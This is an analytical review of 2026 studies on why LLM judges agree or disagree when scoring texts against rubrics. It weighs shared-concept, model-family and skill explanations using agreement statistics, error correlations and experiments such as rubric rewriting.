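Under the shared-concept explanation, models from different families have largely the same concepts of quality, presumably because they learned from much of the same text. Under the family explanation, each developer's data and training give its models distinct concepts, so GPT models and Claude models understand "coherent" differently. The "evaluation dialect" that Siro and colleagues propose is a version of this explanation. Under the skill explanation, models interpret the words the same way but differ in knowledge, strictness and the ability to carry out a check.

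| | Shared concepts | Family concepts | Same reading, unequal skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges from one family, compared with judges from several | Agree equally well | Agree better | Agree better only if they are closer in ability |
| Errors | Common to all families | Common mainly within a family | Common to judges of similar ability |
| Rewriting a disputed clause | Changes little | Raises agreement | Changes little, unless it makes the check easier |
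| Rubrics that models write separately | Cover the same things | Cover different things | Stronger models' rubrics cover more |

Models may agree for different reasons on different criteria. They could also share a concept of quality that people don't, and their agreement would then predict human opinion poorly.

### Judges from one family and judges from several

*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) had five judges score texts from three datasets with the datasets' own rubrics. The judges were three Claude models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5), GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The table gives the average weighted kappa between pairs of judges, first among the Claude models and then among the three small models from different developers (Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite).

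| Dataset | Three Claude judges | Three small judges (Haiku, Luna, Flash-Lite) |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.707 | 0.578 |
| HealthBench | 0.410 | 0.378 |
| USR | 0.704 | 0.635 |

The Claude judges agreed more closely on all three datasets, as the family explanation predicts. But Opus and Sonnet are also larger than any model in the other group, so the skill explanation predicts the same result. As Han and Kim point out, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the developer.

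*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) comes closer to separating the effects of model family and ability. Judges chose the better of two answers, and a choice counted as an error if it differed from the benchmark's label. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, the average correlation between judges' errors was 0.40 among three Gemini models and 0.42 among frontier models from different developers. It was only 0.07 between a frontier model and a small open-weight model. Judges of similar ability therefore made similar errors, and sharing a developer did not visibly increase the similarity.

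Wrong labels could produce much of this pattern, though. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 matched 91% to 93% of the labels, and their errors correlated at 0.56. Suppose that 5% of the labels were wrong and that each judge made independent mistakes on 3% of the pairs. Each judge would then match 92% of the labels, and their apparent errors would correlate at 0.59 because they would usually disagree with the same wrong labels. Wrong labels could also hide a family effect, because good judges from every family would be marked wrong on the same pairs.

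Before the experiment, Hossain and colleagues predicted that errors would correlate more within a model family than across families. For their small judges, the correlation was 0.19 higher within families on UltraFeedback, as predicted, but 0.08 lower on RewardBench. This is a weak test because each family had only one model, run with two different prompts.

Two other results suggest that judges from the same family are at least somewhat alike. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses a panel of 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping, reports error correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Some of the pairs within a family may be one model with two prompts, which would inflate the first figure. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 judges for Indian languages. A pair of Qwen3 models was the fourth most similar of the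 91 pairs, with a similarity of 0.50 compared with an average of 0.16. The three most similar pairs each came from two different developers, and the paper concludes that similarity doesn't follow family, despite the high rank of the Qwen3 pair.

Families probably do differ somewhat, but none of these studies found a difference large enough to explain most of the disagreement between judges.

### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

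If judges disagree because a clause allows several readings, clearer wording should increase their agreement. Han and Kim tested this with Claude Opus 5.5 as the editor. It split the SummEval and USR rubrics into clauses and left 34 standard HealthBench criteria unchanged, which gave 75 clauses in total. The five judges then applied the clauses to about a fifth of the texts.

For each quality in a rubric, such as coherence, a program picked the clauses on which pairs of judges disagreed most often. It picked at most half of the clauses for that quality, and no more than five. The editor, which never saw human scores, rewrote each of these clauses using the texts on which the judges had split and the judges' reasons. Where suitable texts existed, it also attached up to two pairs of examples, each with one text that every judge had passed and one that every judge had failed. This produced 23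 rewritten clauses.

As a control, the same editor used the same instructions to rewrite 23 clauses chosen at random from the others. The table shows how the results on the remaining texts changed. Agreement between judges is measured with Krippendorff's alpha. Agreement with people is measured with a different statistic for each dataset (Kendall's tau for SummEval, the F1 score for HealthBench and Spearman's correlation for USR), so only the direction of the change can be compared across datasets.

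| Dataset | Between judges, compared with the original rubric | Between judges, compared with the random-clause control | With people, compared with the original rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
| USR | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

Han and Kim decided in advance to count a change in alpha only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero. Only the SummEval results met both criteria. On SummEval, agreement between judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646, while agreement with the experts stayed about the same (the interval for the change was −0.037 to 0.021).

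The SummEval result is evidence that some of the judges' disagreement came from the wording, not just from differences in skill. The control rules out that any rewriting by Claude would have reduced disagreement as much. It can't rule out that the new wording made the checks easier rather than clearer, because the judges initially disagreed less about the control clauses and so had less room to improve.

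Differences in how the judges read the clauses did not closely match model family. After Claude clarified the clauses, agreement on SummEval rose more in the mixed group, from 0.578 to 0.654, but it also rose among the Claude judges, from 0.707 to 0.757. If all the Claude models had already read the clauses the same way, the clarification should have helped only the mixed group, so they must have read some clauses differently from each other.

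Unsurprisingly, the extra agreement brought the judges no closer to the experts. Suppose half the judges think a clause against "unnecessary detail" rules out quotations and the other half don't. An editor can make them unanimous by specifying either reading, but without human scores it can match the experts' reading only by luck. On SummEval, tau was higher after the random edits (0.516) than after the targeted ones (0.494), although the interval for the difference just reaches zero.

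The HealthBench result is less informative, because the five rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of the test items. Even if alpha had risen by 0.2 on those items, the overall alpha would have risen by only about 0.03.

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners and three language models marked essays for the Thai bar exam. In one disputed case, all six noticed that the candidate had failed to name the same legal provision, but the marking rules don't specify which band such an answer belongs in. One examiner put it in a low band and two put it in a high one, while all three models chose the middle. The same split appeared in all three disputed cases for that question. The models shared an interpretation of the ambiguous rule that none of the examiners held.

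### When judges agree with each other more than with people

Mukherjee and colleagues measured how common this is. They subtract the average from each judge's scores and treat the resulting list of numbers as an arrow in a space with one dimension per text. The cosine of the angle between two such arrows is the correlation r between the two sets of scores, so

θ = arccos |r|

A correlation of 1 gives an angle of 0°, a correlation of 0.5 gives 60°, and no correlation gives 90°. The angle adds no information to the correlation, but the picture helps to explain the effect of averaging several judges. If their arrows cluster around a common direction, the average moves towards that direction, which may still be far from the human arrow.

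The researchers used 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people had rated each answer, and five models from different developers judged it: DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama-3.3-70B. The "task quality" rubric measures whether the answer meets requirements a judge can verify. The researchers class the other two rubrics as subjective. The first three numeric columns show average correlations between pairs of individual raters.

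| Rubric | Judge and judge | Judge and person | Person and person | Judges' angle | One person's angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 60.7° | 56.4° |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 75.4° | 64.4° |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 73.1° | 63.8° |

Each angle is between a rater's ratings and the average of two people's ratings. For the last column, the researchers compared the held-out third person's ratings with that same average. Using the same average matters because an average is less noisy than one person's ratings, so a judge compared with an average looks better than a person compared with one other person.

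On the two subjective rubrics, judges agreed with each other about as well as people did, but noticeably less with people. Noise alone can't explain this. If judges and people were all imperfect measures of the same quality, the correlation between a judge and a person should be about

√(r between judges × r between people)

For linguistic acceptability, this is √(0.356 × 0.357), or 0.36, while the observed value is 0.207. Dividing 0.207 by 0.36 estimates how strongly the standard that judges share correlates with the standard that people share. The estimate is 0.58 for linguistic acceptability, 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.83 for task quality.

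This counts against the family explanation, since models from five developers have something in common beyond what they share with people. But they don't have much in common. A correlation of 0.35 means that only about a third of the variation in a judge's scores comes from a standard it shares with the others.

It is less clear whether what the judges share is a concept. Calling hallucinations subjective is odd, because an answer either contains an invented fact or doesn't. Judges might agree with each other on that rubric because they have the same gaps in their knowledge of daily life in India, in which case they could understand the word "hallucination" just as people do. The contrast between verifiable and subjective criteria also relies on only one verifiable rubric.

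Averaging the judges brought them closer to the human average, but only up to a point. For task quality, the average of two judges (at an angle of 55.5° to the human average) was already closer than a single person. For linguistic acceptability, the angle fell from 75.4° with one judge to 67.6° with five, and the researchers estimate that adding judges would never bring it below 66.5°, compared with 64.4° for one person. For hallucinations, the estimated limit is 64.6°, less than a degree from the human figure. A large panel of judges would therefore do almost as well as one extra person, even on the subjective rubrics.

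The gap was larger on a second benchmark, which has medical questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. When judges chose between two answers, the average kappa was 0.445 between judges and 0.128 between judges and people.

### Different judges, the same mistakes

Rao and Callison-Burch looked at individual mistakes. Besides Perplexity's Decider, they tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities for the permitted answers without writing any reasoning. Such a model might make mistakes in different places than ordinary judges do. They compared Jev with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion.

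The researchers took the 12 errors about which Jev was most confident from each of seven datasets with scaled criteria. The three ordinary judges gave 252 verdicts on these 84 cases, and 242 (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. About 50% would have repeated it if the errors were independent. The researchers calculated this figure from how often each judge gave the same wrong answer to other texts with the same criterion and human label, so it already accounts for a general tendency to score low. With the Decider in place of Jev, 86.5% of verdicts repeated the wrong answer, compared with 47.9% expected if the errors were independent.

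Rao and Callison-Burch list several possible causes, which their data can't separate:

- The judges may all read the criteria too literally.
- The human raters may have followed conventions that the rubric text doesn't mention.
- The models' training may have given them similar expectations.
- The models may be reluctant to give the highest scores.
- The human raters may have disagreed, so that the label is itself doubtful.

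The judges agreed with each other more than with the labels on all seven datasets, but doubtful labels probably explain much of this difference. On the six datasets with several raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on texts the raters disagreed about. On four of those six, the judges matched the labels at least as well as one rater matched the average of the others.

On ELLIPSE, a set of essays by learners of English, the four judges (Jev and the three ordinary models) agreed with the labels much less than a human rater did, with an average weighted kappa of 0.18 compared with 0.50. People gave the top two levels to 36.3% of the cases, while none of the four judges gave them to more than 4.2%. The judges had no sample essays and read a shortened version of the rubric, so they had little way of knowing what standard to apply to learners' essays. That would mean they lacked a grading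 convention, not that they had a different concept of good English.

The Decider's result is hard to explain on that account. The Decider was given the same text, and with one way of asking the question it gave the labelled score on ELLIPSE 51.0% of the time, compared with 51.4% for human raters. Its training data include human ratings of other texts, which may have led it to use the upper part of a scale more often, but Rao and Callison-Burch do not explain the result.

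The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) seem to share a broader idea of what counts as a contradiction than the human annotators had. They labelled 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. About half of the 51 errors came from calling something a contradiction when the human label was different.

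Common errors also reduce what a unanimous verdict is worth. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel contains about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For the nine judges, ρ was 0.391, which gives 2.2. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 in the RewardBench experiment, three judges counted as only 1.4.

### Rubrics that models write separately

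All of these judges received the same criteria, whereas Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, let judges choose their own. GPT-5.1, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored two models' responses to 100 writing tasks. Before scoring, each judge had to set out background knowledge about the kind of text, name biases that might affect its scores, and write a rubric for the task. The researchers then made the judges share more and more of the rubric. The table shows the average correlation between two judges' scores.

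| What the judges shared | Responses by DeepSeek-R1 | Responses by Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (each wrote its own rubric) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Five headings, each judge writing its own criteria | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| A full rubric by Claude (GPT and Gemini only) | 0.61 | 0.65 |

The headings were Content, Style, Structure, Language and Creativity. With these alone, the judges agreed about as well as they did with a complete rubric, although each wrote its own criteria for each heading. Models from three developers therefore seem to interpret such general terms in much the same way, which also fits the earlier finding that Sun and colleagues' bank of criteria kept most of its accuracy with judges from other developers. The models agree far less about which qualities to assess when they aren't given headings.

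The low correlations for separate rubrics may overstate how different the models are, because two rubrics written by the same model for the same task might also lead to quite different scores. Song and colleagues didn't test this. They also report higher correlations for their method, 0.43 and 0.53, in the paper's main comparison, and don't clearly explain the difference.

One study concludes that judges normally agree because they reward the same surface features. In one of its examples, the task was to write an investor pitch for an education technology start-up in China after 2021. The response proposed a business in paid tutoring for schoolchildren, which the government had banned in 2021. Using the benchmark's ordinary rubric, Claude gave the response 9.3 out of 10 and Gemini gave it 9.9, and both praised its professional presentation. When the judges had to recall relevant knowledge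 before scoring, Claude lowered its score to 6.5, GPT gave 3.7, and Gemini again gave 9.9.

Claude evidently knew about the ban but hadn't used this knowledge, which fits the skill explanation. This case also shows that two judges can agree because both overlook the same problem. Song and colleagues had no human scores, so it is unclear how often this happens. Without such scores, lower agreement could mean that the judges had begun to look more deeply or that their scores had become noisier.

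### Editing an answer for one rubric and scoring it with another

Comparing scores on existing texts can make two rubrics look more alike than they are. If good answers tend to be good in every respect, a rubric about accuracy and one about style will produce similar rankings. Skalnes and colleagues avoid this with a method they call interventional transfer, in which they edit an answer to pass every criterion in one rubric and then score it with another.

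The model that edits the answer changes as little as possible, and the measure is

Q⁺ = (criteria passed after the edit − criteria passed before) / criteria failed before

where all the counts refer to the second rubric. In the opposite test, the model edits the answer to fail every criterion in the first rubric, and the measure is

Q⁻ = (criteria passed before the edit − criteria passed after) / criteria passed before

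For example, suppose an answer passes six of an expert's ten criteria. If editing the answer to meet a model's rubric raises that number to seven, Q⁺ is 1/4, or 25%. If editing the original answer to violate that rubric lowers the number to two, Q⁻ is 4/6, or 67%.

The test used 105 HealthBench questions with their expert criteria, reworded so that passing a criterion was always good. Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Opus-5 wrote rubrics from the questions alone. GPT-5.6-Terra wrote the answers and edited them.

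Answers made worse on one rubric also got worse on the other. When Terra changed its answers to fail a model's rubric, they also failed 55% to 70% of the expert criteria they had passed before. When it changed them to fail the expert rubric, they failed 40% to 65% of the model's criteria they had passed before. Making the answers pass a model's rubric did little to improve them on the expert one. With Opus-5's rubrics, they passed 11% of the expert criteria they had failed before, and the gains with the other two models' rubrics were not clearly above zero.

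Part of the contrast comes from length. The edits that made answers fail a model's whole rubric cut them to 42% of their original length on average, and an answer that loses more than half its words will fail many criteria in any rubric. But the contrast remained when Terra edited for one criterion at a time, which shortened the answers by only 8%. Making an answer fail a criterion from a model's rubric then changed at least one expert verdict in 43% to 53% of cases, while making it meet a criterion it had failed changed one in 13% to 18%.

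The asymmetry makes sense because the criteria an answer already passes mostly concern things GPT-5.6-Terra included, such as telling a patient with chest pain to seek help, and both experts and other models are likely to list these too. The criteria the answer fails concern things it left out, and the models and the experts mostly listed different omissions.

Opus-5's rubrics produced gains 11 percentage points larger than Qwen's, with an interval from 4 to 17. This fits the skill explanation, since Opus-5 is much stronger. But Skalnes and colleagues compared each model only with the experts. The three models' rubrics may all have required the same additions, which would mean the models share a concept of a good medical answer that differs from the experts'. Or each model's rubrics may have required different additions.

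### The same word with different effects

To measure the operational semantics of a word such as "witty", meaning its practical effect on what a model writes, Jones and colleagues take a plain prompt and a text that the model wrote when the prompt also contained the word. They then calculate how the model's internal representation of the plain prompt would have to change to make that text more likely:

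e(w) = ∇ log p(text written with w | plain prompt)

The researchers take the gradient ∇ with respect to the representation and average it over 100 prompts. Two words have a similar practical meaning for the model if their averages point in nearly the same direction. They then look for word pairs that are similar for the model but that people expect to have different effects, and test these pairs on new texts.

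GPT-4's comparisons of the texts confirmed many of the mismatches. It judged that Mistral 7B's answers became more harassing in 78% of cases when the model edited them to be "witty", and that Llama 3 8B's became more demeaning in every case when edited to be "humorous".

This shows that a model's use of a word can differ from what people expect, but not that the model has a different concept of what the word means. Llama 3 8B's "enthusiastic" article about the James Webb Space Telescope included a false claim about a discovery on Mars. The model may share people's concept of enthusiasm but lack the skill to write enthusiastically without making things up. Both models are small and old, and the researchers tested them as writers, not as judges.

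The paper didn't compare the two models with each other either. Each model has its own internal space, so one can't compare the directions directly, but one could compare the lists of words that each model treats as similar. If the family explanation is right, two Llama models should have more similar lists than a Llama and a Mistral model of the same size.

### Differences in strictness, knowledge and reporting

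*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) concludes that different models don't share a definition of safety, mainly because judges were fairly consistent with themselves but not with each other. But a fixed difference in strictness would produce the same pattern, since two judges can agree completely about which answers are more dangerous and still set different thresholds for calling an answer unsafe.

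In Sunkavalli's audit of essay scoring, the model judges' strictness varied by 15% to 33% of the scale on essay sets where two trained human raters differed by only 0.7% to 1.0%. This somewhat overstates the contrast, because a dozen judges will usually spread more widely than two. Still, it suggests that people learn something from being trained to use a scale that a model doesn't get from the rubric's text.

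A judge's strictness is partly tied to how it interprets the rubric. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubric in Portuguese, the order of the judges from strictest to most lenient hardly changed (Kendall's tau was 0.89). With an English paraphrase, tau was only 0.56, so some judges' strictness depended on the exact words. A judge that calls fewer essays "well organised" could be stricter or could interpret the phrase differently, and its scores alone may not show which.

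A judge's explanation sometimes shows that it shares a concept of quality even when its verdict is wrong. Before their main experiment, Han and Kim tried out a HealthBench criterion that an answer meets only if it doesn't ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged an answer that consisted only of such questions. It explained correctly that the answer should fail, but then marked the criterion as met. Haiku had understood the criterion and misreported the result, probably because of the negation. GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict without an explanation.

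In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap inside the model. They had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, each with 27 billion parameters, score summaries from SummEval, and recorded each model's internal activity just before it gave a score. They used a sparse autoencoder to break this activity down into separate features. They kept the few dozen features that were active mainly on summaries experts had rated well, or mainly on ones experts had rated badly, and fitted a simple regression to predict the experts' ratings from them. The table shows how well the judge's own scores and the regression's predictions each agree with the expert ratings on 320 new summaries, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

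| Criterion | Gemma's score | Gemma's features | Qwen's score | Qwen's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |

For fluency, both judges' scores were worse than useless by this measure, and Gemma's were much worse than Qwen's. Yet the two models' features predicted the experts' ratings about equally well. This fits the skill explanation, since the models seem to represent similar information about a summary but turn it into different scores. The pattern doesn't hold for consistency, where Gemma's scores were better than the predictions from its features.

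The comparison also favours the features, because the regression learned from 1,280 expert ratings how high the experts tend to score, while the judges had only the rubric. Strictness alone can make alpha negative. If the experts gave every summary a 5 and a judge gave every summary a 3, alpha would be about −1, and a regression could remove the disagreement by adding two points to each of the judge's scores. Fitting the same kind of regression to the judges' reported scores would show how much of the gap is due to strictness and how much to information missing from the scores.
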